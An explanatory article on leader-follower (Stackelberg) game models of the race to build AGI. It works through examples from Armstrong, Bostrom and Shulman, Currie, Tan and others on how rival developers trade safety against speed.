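# Leader-follower (Stackelberg) models of the race to AGI

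## What is a leader-follower race model, and why must the leader look ahead?

A leader-follower model describes a contest in which one side commits to a choice and the other sees that choice before making its own. It is also called a Stackelberg model, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who set out the idea in his 1934 book on imperfect competition, *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. In models of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can do, the two sides are companies or countries that each want to build AGI first. The side that commits first is the *leader*. The other is the *follower*, which can either race to overtake the leader or accept losing.

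Such a race is dangerous because care takes time. A developer that tests its system thoroughly, or holds it back until researchers understand it, gives up part of its lead. Skipping this work lets a developer finish sooner, but makes its system more likely to cause a catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that those willing to abandon safety altogether may finish first, and that worry about a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. The same worry arises in the current debate on "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for this in September 2026, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg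 and Koh, 2026) points out one obstacle, which is that a firm may expect its competitors to keep going at full speed while it holds back.

In a leader-follower model, one side first decides how fast or how carefully to build, expecting the other to see the decision and respond. Committing first is different from being ahead in capability, although in most AGI models the same side commits first and is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh instead call the more capable firm the leader, in a game where both firms can change speed at any moment. Below, "leader" always means the side that commits first.

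### Best responses and empty threats

A side's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other side does. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A small game from the University of Pisa's lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2025) shows how much the order of moves can matter. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

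| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Leader plays down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both sides choose at once, up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The leader gets 2 rather than 1 if the follower goes left, and 4 rather than 3 if the follower goes right. The follower's best response to up is left, so the only Nash equilibrium is up and left, which gives each side 2. Now suppose the leader commits first. If it plays up, the follower goes left and the leader gets 2. If it plays down, the follower goes right, to get 1 rather than 0, and the leader gets 3. The leader should therefore play down, which it would never do if both sides chose at once.

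Solving a game this way, from the last move to the first, is called *backward induction*. It rests on the strong assumption that all players know each of them will act rationally at every point where they might have to move, even points that play will never reach (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Backward Induction*, lecture notes). In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) apply the method to regulators and AI firms and describe the leader's strategy as "the best response to the best response".

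The assumption rules out bluffs. Suppose the follower announces that it will play left no matter what. A leader that believes this will play up, and the result is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game because the follower never has to carry out its threat. But if the leader plays down anyway, the follower gets 0 from left and 1 from right, so a rational follower will play right. In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, every side's plan is a best response from each point of the game onward, including points that play does not reach. Backward induction keeps only subgame perfect equilibria, which excludes those that depend on empty threats.

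### Stackelberg's market

The economist Eric Maskin, praising the English translation of Stackelberg's book, said that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. In the model's simplest version, two firms sell the same good and, to keep the arithmetic short, produce it at no cost. If they sell quantities q1 and q2, the price is 1 − q1 − q2, and each firm's profit is the price times its own quantity.

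When both firms choose at once, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. The UC Davis lecture slides *Stackelberg equilibrium* derive this case for a general price line. When firm 1 moves first, we start by solving for firm 2's choice. Firm 2 sees q1 and maximises its profit, q2(1 − q1 − q2), by choosing q2 = (1 − q1)/2. Firm 1 can predict this reply, so it substitutes it into its own profit, which becomes q1(1 − q1)/2 and is largest at q1 = 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4, the price falls to 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16.

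The leader earns an eighth more than it would if both firms chose at once, and the follower's profit falls by 44 per cent, from 1/9 to 1/16. The leader has filled so much of the market that the follower does best by producing less. The leader gains this advantage only because it cannot reverse its choice. If the follower produces 1/4, the leader would earn more by cutting its own output to 3/8, and a follower that expected this cut would produce more. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the natural example of commitment, a firm already in the market whose factories and warehouses fix its production before the second firm enters.

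Here too, the follower could threaten to produce 1/3 whatever the leader does. If the leader believed the threat, it would produce 1/3 as well. But the threat is empty, because once the leader has produced 1/2, the follower earns 1/16 by cutting its output to 1/4 and only 1/18 by sticking to 1/3.

In a market, the follower adjusts smoothly, cutting its output by half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces. A small misjudgment by the leader reduces its profit only slightly. For example, if it produces 0.55 instead of the optimal 0.5, its profit drops by about one per cent. A race has a single winner, so the follower either overtakes the leader or doesn't. As the leader's choice varies, the follower's response stays the same until the choice crosses a threshold, then switches abruptly to the other.

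That threshold is the *indifference point*, where the follower gets the same payoff from racing as from losing. The *deterring set* contains every leader choice for which the follower's payoff from losing is at least as high as its payoff from racing. A leader that wants to win has to find the best choice in this set, and that choice is often at the set's edge.

### The race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

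*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a race model simple enough to solve by hand. The journal version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

Each team in the race has some capability c at building AI and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A higher s therefore lowers a team's score, but if the team wins, s is also the *survival probability*. The losers' safety levels do not enter into this probability, because their systems never arrive first.

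A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − b to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The *enmity* between the teams, b, is the share of the winner's gain that a loser misses. When b = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when b = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If the winner has safety level s, its expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − b)s. A losing team therefore still benefits from the winner's safety if b is below 1, and the rest of the analysis depends on this.

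The original paper allows any number of teams and several assumptions about how much they know about capabilities. A leader-follower version needs only two teams that both know the *capability gap* Δ between them. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so if the gap is 0.3, the stronger team can choose a safety level 0.3 higher than the weaker team's and still tie.

Delay itself carries no penalty in this model, so a single planner choosing for both teams would pick s = 1 and have the AI built with no risk. This is the *social optimum*. The stronger team would also pick s = 1 if it had no rival.

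### The same race when the stronger side moves first

In the original model, the teams choose their safety levels at the same time. In the sequential version, the stronger team first commits to a safety level s, and the weaker team sees s before choosing its own. This version keeps the original payoffs and changes only the order of moves, but it is not a result from the paper. We can solve it by backward induction, starting with the weaker team, which is the follower.

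To overtake, the follower needs a higher score than the leader, and because it starts Δ behind, its own safety level must fall below s − Δ. It has no reason to go further down than that, since additional cuts bring more risk and no further advantage. The follower's *racing payoff*, the most it can get by overtaking, is therefore s − Δ. (When the leader's s is below Δ, the follower cannot win even with no precautions at all.) Its *losing payoff* is (1 − b)s. Losing is at least as good as racing when

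(1 − b)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to bs ≤ Δ, or

s ≤ Δ/b.

The middle form, bs ≤ Δ, is the easiest to interpret. If the follower could take the leader's place with no loss of safety, it would gain bs, the share of the value that a loser misses. But it has to give up Δ of safety to close the gap, so it stays behind when the gain is no bigger than the added risk.

If the leader's safety level s is no higher than Δ/b, the leader wins and gets s, so it prefers the highest such level, which is Δ/b, or 1 if Δ/b is more than 1. At any higher level, the follower overtakes it with safety s − Δ, and the leader gets only the loser's share, (1 − b)(s − Δ). With enmity b = 0.5 and a gap Δ = 0.3, the indifference point Δ/b is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

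| Leader's safety s | Follower's racing payoff | Follower's losing payoff | Follower's response | Survival probability | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | loses | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | loses | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.35 | races | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | races | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | races | 0.7 | 0.35 |

A leader that ignores the follower picks s = 1, because total safety looks best, and expects a payoff of 1. The follower can then win with a safety level of almost 0.7, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get by losing, so it races. The leader ends up with half of 0.7, or 0.35. A leader that looks ahead picks s = 0.6, which keeps the follower from racing and gives the leader a payoff of 0.6. That is 0.25 more than it gets by ignoring the follower, but it must accept a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

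Near the edge, a small error can sharply reduce the leader's payoff, which doesn't happen in Stackelberg's market. At s = 0.61, the follower would get 0.31 from racing and 0.305 from losing, so it races. The leader's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.155 because it was 0.01 too careful.

A wider gap or lower enmity raises the edge. If Δ were 0.5, with b still at 0.5, the leader could choose total safety and the follower would let it win. At maximum enmity (b = 1), a gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues find the same Δ/b for the stronger team in a model where teams choose simultaneously.

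Foresight helps the leader here, but it is less clear that it helps anyone else. If the leader mistakenly chooses s = 1, the follower builds the AI, and the survival probability and the follower's payoff are both 0.7. If the leader looks ahead, the survival probability drops to 0.6 and the follower's payoff to 0.3. Both sides would prefer to this second outcome one where the leader chooses s = 1 and the follower lets it win, which would give the leader 1 and the follower 0.5. They cannot reach it because the follower does better by racing when the leader chooses s = 1, and the leader knows this.

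A three-move example from MIT OpenCourseWare has the same problem. Two players would each get 3 if their relationship lasted until the third day, but the second player would leave on the second day to get 4 and cannot commit to staying. The first player therefore leaves immediately, and each gets 1.

### What happens at a tie

At exactly 0.6, the follower gets the same payoff whether it races or accepts losing, but the leader gets 0.6 if the follower accepts losing and 0.15 if it races. Under a common convention, which Zhang and colleagues adopt and call optimistic tie-breaking, an indifferent follower chooses what is best for the leader. Under the pessimistic convention, it chooses what is worst for the leader.

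An example from the University of Pisa slides shows that the choice between these conventions can change what the leader does. Two firms sell in whole units, the price is 10 minus total output, and each unit costs 3 to make. If the leader produces four units, the follower earns 2 whether it produces one unit or two, but the leader earns 8 if the follower produces one and 4 if it produces two. An optimistic leader therefore produces four units, while a pessimistic leader produces three, which guarantees it 6.

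The convention matters much less in the race. A pessimistic leader can choose 0.599 and give up almost nothing. Technically it has no best choice, since 0.5999 is better still, but this doesn't matter in practice. The scoring rule may also settle what the follower does. If equal scores count as a win for the leader, the follower has to go slightly below 0.3 to overtake. Winning is then worth slightly less than 0.3 to the follower, so at the threshold it prefers to lose.

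### Why caution invites a challenge

The more cautious the leader is, the more reason the follower has to overtake it. Suppose the leader raises its safety by 0.1. Losing becomes more attractive to the follower because the leader's AI is more likely to work, but the follower receives only the share 1 − b of that improvement, which is 0.05 when b is 0.5. Racing also becomes more attractive, because the leader has slowed down. The follower can now win with 0.1 more safety, and as the winner it keeps the whole 0.1. Whenever enmity is above zero and the follower is able to win, extra caution by the leader makes racing more attractive by a larger amount than it does losing. The leader can therefore discourage a challenge only by going faster, which means being less safe.

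Experimental evidence supports the model's account of why a follower is tempted to develop unsafely, but gives less support to its prediction that a hasty leader makes the follower give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to whether they were ahead or behind, and unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. But once one competitor acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so too. Differences between the two settings could explain this mismatch. Participants in the experiment could react to each other during the race and faced a private risk, whereas in the sequential race each side chooses once and a disaster hits both. Still, the experiment is a reason to treat Δ/b as describing what a calculating follower should do, and to be more cautious about predicting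 that real competitors would give up.

The paradox also depends on the assumption that the leader can make its AI safer only by slowing down. If the leader could make its AI 0.1 safer without losing speed, the follower's payoff from losing would rise by 0.05 and its payoff from racing would not change, so caution would help keep the follower from racing. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include this option, but Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) lets a leader spend on safety and capability separately.

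## When does the follower prefer losing to racing?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give the prize a fixed size. But using AI more aggressively might make both sides richer, and people with more to live for may be less willing to risk their lives. Timothy Currie includes this in a simple race model, which changes why the follower gives up.

The model comes from a draft bachelor's thesis dated 9 February 2026. No later version seems to be public, and the draft has unfinished passages and several minor errors. Formally, both teams choose simultaneously, which allows more than one equilibrium. But the follower compares racing with losing in the same way whether it sees the leader's choice or correctly expects it.

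### The comparison, line by line

Each team chooses an amount of AI use, a. Currie takes the setting from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), where a is the number of years society runs a powerful AI. AI use multiplies consumption by exp(ga), and humanity survives with probability exp(−σa). With g = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, each year raises consumption by about 10 per cent and adds about a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

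Utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Today's consumption is set to 1 and gives utility ū, so after AI use of a, utility is ū + ga. Death gives a utility of 0. Jones sets ū at 6 because Americans value a year of life at roughly six times a year's consumption.

A planner with no rival would maximise (ū + ga)exp(−σa). The best stopping point is where ū + ga = g/σ. With these numbers g/σ is 10, so the social optimum is a = 40. At that point consumption has grown 55-fold and the survival probability is 67 per cent.

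The leader starts Δ ahead and wins ties, so if it uses a, the follower must use slightly more than a + Δ to overtake it. The loser consumes 1 − b times as much as the winner. If b = 0.3, the loser consumes 70 per cent as much, and its utility is lower by −ln(0.7), or 0.357. Enmity here applies to all consumption, including what people had before AI.

Currie writes the follower's two payoffs as

racing: (ū + ga) exp(−σ(a + Δ))

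losing: (ū + ga + ln(1 − b)) exp(−σa).

At the indifference point they are equal. Dividing both by exp(−σa), the chance of surviving the leader's own AI use, leaves

(ū + ga) exp(−σΔ) = ū + ga + ln(1 − b).

Collecting the terms in ū + ga on one side gives

(ū + ga)(1 − exp(−σΔ)) = −ln(1 − b).

The left side is the cost of catching up, which is the extra chance of dying multiplied by the utility that the follower would lose. The right side is the benefit, the extra utility from winning. A final division gives the condition in Currie's form:

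ū + ga = −ln(1 − b) / (1 − exp(−σΔ)).

For a gap of 1.8, the extra chance of dying is 1 − exp(−0.018), or 1.78 per cent. Dividing 0.357 by 0.0178 gives 20, so 6 + 0.1a = 20 and the indifference point is a = 140.

| Leader's AI use | Follower's racing payoff | Follower's losing payoff | Follower's response | Survival probability if the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.58 | 6.46 | races | 67% |
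| 100 | 5.78 | 5.75 | races | 37% |
| 140 | 4.84 | 4.84 | indifferent | 25% |
| 180 | 3.90 | 3.91 | loses | 17% |

As in the race modelled by Armstrong and his co-authors, the leader has to be less careful in order to keep the follower out. The least AI use that deters the follower is three and a half times the social optimum. At that level, the chance of survival falls to 25 per cent, and consumption grows about a millionfold if people survive. The leader's expected utility is 4.9, compared with 6.7 at the social optimum and 6 if nobody used AI.

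Currie's formula for the follower's best response mistakenly has the follower race when the leader's AI use is above the indifference point. In the proof, as in the table, the follower races when the leader's AI use is below that point. The draft also misprints the two survival probabilities, 25% and 67%, as 0.25% and 0.67%.

If the gap is wide enough, the leader can choose the social optimum and still deter the follower. At a = 40 the follower's utility from winning would be 10, so the extra chance of dying has to be at least 0.357/10, or 3.6 per cent, to deter the follower. That requires a gap of about 3.6, twice the one in the example.

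The racing payoff contains a more serious mistake. To overtake, the follower uses AI for 1.8 years more than the leader, but the formula includes only the extra risk and omits the extra growth. Under the model's own rules, the follower's utility should be ū + g(a + Δ). This correction moves the indifference point from 140 to about 239, and survival at that point drops from 25 to 9 per cent.

The gap needed for the social optimum to deter the follower also rises, from 3.6 to about 29. At the social optimum, by definition, the benefit of a little more AI use almost exactly offsets its risk. The follower therefore loses almost nothing by going slightly past a leader who has stopped there, and it becomes the winner. Currie's numbers hold only if the AI use that closes the gap is pure duplication, which adds danger but no income. The rest of the discussion keeps that assumption except where noted,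 but it makes the follower look easier to deter than it would otherwise be.

### Rising risk and shrinking benefits

A leader could discourage a challenge by using more AI, for either of two reasons. Each further step might be more dangerous than the last, so overtaking a fast leader would require taking more risk than overtaking a slow one. Or winning might matter less once both sides are rich.

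In the earlier example from the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, overtaking a totally safe leader removes 30 per cent of the chance of survival, while overtaking a leader at the indifference point removes half of it. Losing half is enough to cancel the gain from winning.

In Currie's model, survival falls exponentially, so closing a gap of 1.8 always removes 1.78 per cent of the remaining chance of survival, whether the leader has used AI for 40 years or 140. Winning always adds 0.357 to utility, but this falls from 3.6 per cent of the winner's utility at a = 40 to 1.78 per cent at a = 140. A poor follower will therefore accept a small risk of death to raise its consumption by 43 per cent, from 70 to 100 per cent of the winner's, but a rich one will not.

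In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the same wealth effect to argue that a richer society will sacrifice more for safety. Currie is unsure how much the effect would matter in a real race, and finds it hard to imagine China dropping out because the United States promised enough growth for everyone. To prefer losing, a follower also has to trust the winner to share the gains.

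Currie expects rising risk to matter more in practice, and suggests a survival probability of exp(−σa²) to represent it. If σ is 0.0001, closing a gap of 1.8 removes 1.5 per cent of the remaining chance of survival when the leader uses 40 and 4.9 per cent when it uses 140. This seems the more plausible account of why a fast leader would deter a follower, because it doesn't require anyone to become a million times richer.

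### What moves the indifference point

Each row below changes one number in the example and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Indifference point | Survival probability there |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0.3, Δ = 1.8, g = 0.1, σ = 0.01) | 140 | 25% |
| Enmity 0.2 | 65 | 52% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 329 | 4% |
| Gap 1 | 298 | 5% |
| Gap 3 | 61 | 55% |
| Growth 0.2 | 70 | 50% |
| Danger 0.02 | 41 | 44% |

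Enmity and the gap work in the same direction as in the earlier race. Faster growth raises the loser's consumption as well as the winner's, so both sides need less AI use to reach the level of wealth at which winning stops being worth the risk. This is more surprising, because one might expect a bigger prize to make the race fiercer. Doubling growth also raises the social optimum from 40 to 70, where it meets the indifference point.

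More dangerous AI makes the outcome safer here, because the follower is less willing to catch up. This depends on the follower knowing about the danger. If it believed σ was 0.009 when the true value was 0.01, its indifference point would be 162, and a leader who chose 140 would face a challenge. Currie concludes that raising awareness of AI risk could be especially valuable, and warns that some team may badly underestimate the danger.

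Survival rises with σ under logarithmic utility, contrary to Currie's description of the effect of danger as U-shaped. If extra consumption loses its value more quickly than under logarithmic utility, the effect is U-shaped, with survival lowest at middling levels of danger.

How quickly it does so matters more than anything in the table. Jones also considers a utility function with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, under which even infinite consumption yields only finite utility. The planner then uses AI for 4.5 years instead of 40, and accepts a 4 per cent risk of extinction instead of 33 per cent. Putting the same coefficient into Currie's formula moves the indifference point from 140 to about 13, with survival at 88 per cent. Including the follower's growth from catching up raises it only to 16. Logarithmic utility therefore accounts for the dramatic figures in the example and much of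 the error from leaving that growth out of the draft. Jones finds that function unappealing for this purpose, because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

Currie also lets the follower start out poorer than the leader. A poorer follower values extra consumption more and its own survival less, so it races harder. If it starts with half the leader's consumption, its indifference point rises from 140 to about 147. A country that is behind in AI may well be poorer for the same reason, and Currie links the two by setting the follower's initial consumption at exp(−gΔ). A wider gap then makes catching up riskier but also makes the follower more willing to take the risk. The added risk usually matters far more. For example, widening the gap from 1.8 to 2.8 still cuts the indifference point from 142 to 72. A wider gap makes the race less safe only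 in extreme cases, typically when the follower has a tiny fraction of the leader's consumption.

### Tan's cancellation effect

In Currie's model, the more the follower has to lose, the easier it is to deter. If ū were 7 instead of 6, the indifference point would fall by 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), by the finance researcher David Tan, instead concludes that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether rational players race. An earlier version appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*.

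Tan looks at the end of the race, when either side could deploy AGI and each fears that the other will do so first. Deploying costs I. With probability p the AGI is safe and worth V, and otherwise it causes a ruin that costs each side D. In the simplest case the winner takes everything, so the payoffs are

deploying first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)D.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − p)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is therefore better whenever pV is more than I. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

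Suppose p is 0.5, V is 8, I is 1 and D is 10. Deploying first gives 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, which is worse than a world without AGI. Letting the rival deploy gives −5, so the player deploys. If D were 100, the payoffs would be −47 and −50. The difference would still be 3, so the player would still deploy.

Deploying first beats waiting once V exceeds I/p, which is 2 in this example. It beats having nobody build an AGI only once V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which is 12 when D is 10 and 102 when D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had built one. The region is wider when the catastrophe would be worse. In a policy article for the Lowy Institute, Tan contrasts this with an ordinary market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

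Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about 0, so the harm from ruin lowers only the payoff from striking. Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself. Both sides might conclude that D is larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect the comparison.

Sharing the prize would still help. If the side that holds back receives a share S of the value, the threshold for deploying first becomes I/(p(1 − 2S)), which grows without bound as S approaches one half. This is the counterpart of lowering enmity. A penalty on only the side that deploys would also help, because it does not cancel out.

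People may be less sensitive to the size of private risks than this implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, raising the maximum private risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development.

### Does racing add any risk?

Currie and Tan disagree because they make different assumptions about whether getting ahead adds risk. In Tan's model, both payoffs contain the same p, so a player that deploys first faces the same risk it would have faced from its rival. In Currie's model, the follower has to take an extra risk to get ahead. If the gap between the two sides is 0, that extra risk disappears and both payoffs contain the same survival probability. No amount of AI use by the leader will then deter the follower, which is Tan's result.

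The cancellation also fails in Tan's own model once the two sides differ in safety. Suppose the follower can win only by rushing, which lowers p from the leader's 0.5 to 0.4. With V at 8 and I at 1, racing gives the follower 2.2 − 0.6D and losing gives it −0.5D. The follower races if D is below 22 and prefers to lose if D is above 22, so a large enough catastrophe deters it from racing.

Tan considers only the reverse case, in which a player believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Fear of ruin then gives the player a reason to race, and that reason grows stronger as the potential ruin gets worse. Tan notes that the heads of several AI companies have justified joining the race this way. Greater danger can therefore make a follower either less or more willing to race, depending on how safe it believes its own AGI would be compared with its rival's.

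Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree with Currie on the facts. Their argument depends on the assumption that racing increases risk, because speed leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt. That seems right for a follower that would have to skip months of testing to get ahead. It is less convincing in the situation Tan describes, where two developers are level, use similar methods and could each deploy tomorrow.

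How much risk the follower adds by racing also depends on what the leader is doing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives each of two countries a choice between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that country wins. Racing makes a country more likely, but not certain, to win. Suppose that enmity is total, uncertainty about the technology is low, and the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The paper's formulas then imply that the follower will pause if the leader has paused and a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the leader is racing, that ratio has to be at least 13.4, because most of the danger is there whether or not the follower races.

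For any cost between those two figures, the follower pauses if the leader pauses and races if the leader races. This reverses the pattern in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, where a cautious leader encourages the follower to challenge it. It is closer to the experiment, where one player's unsafe choices made the other more likely to choose unsafely too. To win in the earlier model, the follower always has to be less safe than the leader by the size of the gap. Here, a racing follower takes the same 15 per cent risk whatever the leader does, and a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Unlike in Currie's model, a wider gap also makes the follower harder to deter, because a follower that is far behind would almost never win without racing, and its racing is dangerous only if it wins.

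In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), risk depends on the frontier, the most advanced technology that either of two firms has reached. A firm that is behind adds no risk until it catches up. After that, each step raises its profits by some percentage but brings some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If its rival has stopped, the firm stops too once the chance of disaster is at least as large as the percentage gain. For example, it would not accept a 2 per cent risk to raise its profits by 1 per cent. But if the rival keeps going, the frontier advances anyway, so the firm can't reduce the risk by stopping.

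## How does the leader choose among the strategies that deter?

In the two races above, each side makes a single choice, so a leader that wants to win only has to compare its ideal with one indifference point. The second model in Currie's thesis lets each side invest in speed and safety separately. Many combinations can then deter the follower, and the leader has to find the one that suits it best.

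### Buying speed and safety separately

Currie calls this model a "Stackelberg-type game", since here, unlike in the simpler model, the leader moves first. Each side has an output of 1, which it divides between consumption c, capability spending k and safety spending x:

c = 1 − k − x.

Capability spending buys computing power, or compute, and the first side to accumulate enough of it builds AGI. Compute gets cheaper at a steady rate w, so the time until AGI is

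T = ln(1 + μτ/k)/w.

Here τ measures how hard AGI is to build and μ is the price a side pays for compute. The leader's price is 1 and the follower's is 1.6, a ratio Currie bases on the United States' compute advantage over China. The capability gap in this model is therefore a lasting difference in cost, and neither side has a head start. With the baseline numbers, the leader gets AGI in about seven years if it spends 2 per cent of its output on capability, and in about five if it spends 4 per cent.

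The survival probability depends on the winner's safety spending and on how long the winner takes:

S = 1 − (1 − φ)δ − φδ exp(−α(x/x₀)^λ T).

Without any safety spending, the risk of catastrophe is δ, which is 0.9 in the baseline. Safety research can remove up to a share φ of that risk, where φ is also 0.9. The chance of survival is therefore 10 per cent without safety spending and can never exceed 91 per cent with it. The constants α and x₀ set how effective the spending is. The exponent λ, at 0.8, reflects the diminishing returns to having more people work on safety at once.

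The formula multiplies the effect of safety spending by T, because research takes time as well as money. If AGI arrives in five years instead of seven, a side has to spend about 50 per cent more per year on safety to keep the same chance of survival. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to expect something like this. Much safety research evaluates existing systems, and a race leaves less time to study each generation.

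Until AGI arrives, each side's utility comes from its own consumption. Afterwards, if humanity survives, the winner gets a future worth V and the loser gets (1 − b)V, where b is enmity and equals 0.3 in the baseline. Enmity reduces the loser's utility directly here, whereas in the simpler model it reduced the loser's consumption.

Safety spending comes out of consumption and does not delay AGI, whereas caution does in the earlier race model of Armstrong and his co-authors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is closer to Armstrong's assumption, since its firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and putting more into safety means they reach AGI later.

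### The solution as a procedure

Zhang and colleagues describe a Stackelberg game as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. Here that means solving the follower's problem for each of the leader's possible speeds in turn:

1. Pick a level of capability spending for the leader, k1.
2. Work out what the follower must spend to match it. This is k2 = μ2·k1, or 1.6 times k1. Ties go to the leader, so overtaking takes a tiny amount more.
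3. Find the follower's best safety spending, x2, if it races at that speed. It should keep adding to x2 until the gain in survival no longer makes up for the lost consumption.
4. Compute the follower's racing payoff from k2 and x2, and its losing payoff for each possible x1. A follower that accepts losing spends nothing on capability or safety, because neither would affect the outcome.
5. Find the smallest x1 at which the losing payoff is as high as the racing payoff.
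6. Find the x1 that the leader would prefer at this speed if it had no rival, and take the larger of the two.
7. Repeat this for every k1, and choose the pair of k1 and x1 that gives the leader the highest payoff.

Step 5 has an exact formula. Write h for the discounted number of years before AGI, D for the discount on everything that comes after it, c2 for a racing follower's consumption, and S1 and S2 for the survival probabilities if the leader or the follower wins. The follower is indifferent when

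u(c2)h + S2·D·V = u(1)h + (1 − b)·S1·D·V.

Solving for S1 gives the survival probability that the leader has to provide:

S1 = [S2 − (u(1) − u(c2))·h/(D·V)] / (1 − b).

The term after S2 is the consumption that a racing follower gives up, converted into an equivalent loss of survival. If that term is small, the leader's AGI has to be 1/(1 − b) times as likely to turn out well as the follower's, which is 1.43 times when b is 0.3.

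Step 6 uses the larger number because, with speed fixed, more safety always raises the payoff from losing and does not change the payoff from racing, so any x1 above the smallest one that deters also deters. In a one-variable version that Currie uses as an illustration, the leader chooses the *smaller* of its ideal and the indifference point, as it does in the race modeled by Armstrong and his co-authors.

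The search over k1 has no closed-form solution, so the draft solves it numerically and plots the results for one baseline set of parameters and for changes to one parameter at a time. Step 2 also assumes that a racing follower wants to go no faster than it has to. Currie derives this from concavity, which means that each extra unit of capability spending adds less to the follower's payoff than the one before. The algebra is intractable, so anyone using the model has to check concavity numerically for every set of parameters. Even concavity isn't quite enough, because if the leader were extremely slow, the follower might pass it by a wide margin just to get AGI sooner.

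### Two ways to deter

A leader can spend more on capability, which makes racing dearer, or more on safety, which makes losing more tolerable.

The first lever works partly by raising the follower's costs, since each extra unit the leader spends on compute forces a racing follower to spend 1.6. It also speeds up the race, which leaves the follower fewer years to make its own AGI safe. In the baseline this second effect is probably much stronger, because the expense alone would hardly discourage the follower. If we value present consumption as in the simpler model, where a year of life is worth six years' consumption, V is about 780 and a year at today's consumption is worth 6. Giving up three quarters of its consumption for five years would then hurt the follower only as much as a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the chance of survival.

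The second lever, safety spending, has a limit because no leader can offer a survival probability above 91 per cent. A loser with b at 0.3 values that only as much as winning with a survival probability of 63.7 per cent. If a follower could do better than that by racing, no amount of safety spending by the leader would deter it. The baseline numbers also show the cost of approaching the limit. This table ignores the consumption the follower gives up by racing. Including it would lower the requirements slightly.

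| Survival if the follower races and wins | Survival the leader must provide | Leader's safety spending, as a multiple of the racing follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 71% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 86% | 3.7 |
| 63% | 90% | 5.9 |
| 64% | more than 91% | impossible |

A slow leader gives the follower more time for safety work, which puts the follower towards the bottom of this table. Currie finds the same pattern in the plots. As k1 falls, the leader must spend more on safety to keep the follower out, until deterrence becomes impossible. The leader chooses a speed slightly above the slowest one that still deters, because at that slowest speed safety spending would take too much of its consumption.

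Capability spending and safety spending can both end up above the social optimum. The race drives up capability spending. Safety spending can be excessive because the leader has to make up for the years it lost by hurrying and also has to satisfy the follower. Despite the extra spending, risk is higher in equilibrium than under the social planner, utility is lower and AGI comes sooner. A leading developer's large safety budget is therefore poor evidence that competition is doing no harm.

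Currie's draft illustrates the choice with the United States and China, both close to AGI. If the United States advances slowly, China overtakes it unless the United States spends a very large amount on safety. If the United States spends moderately on both capabilities and safety, China could still overtake it, but the cost and risk would not be worth it. Spending heavily on capabilities and a little on safety would also deter China from racing, but the United States prefers moderate spending on both. Currie finds it plausible that China would demand extra safety measures in exchange for not racing.

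### A grid small enough to solve by hand

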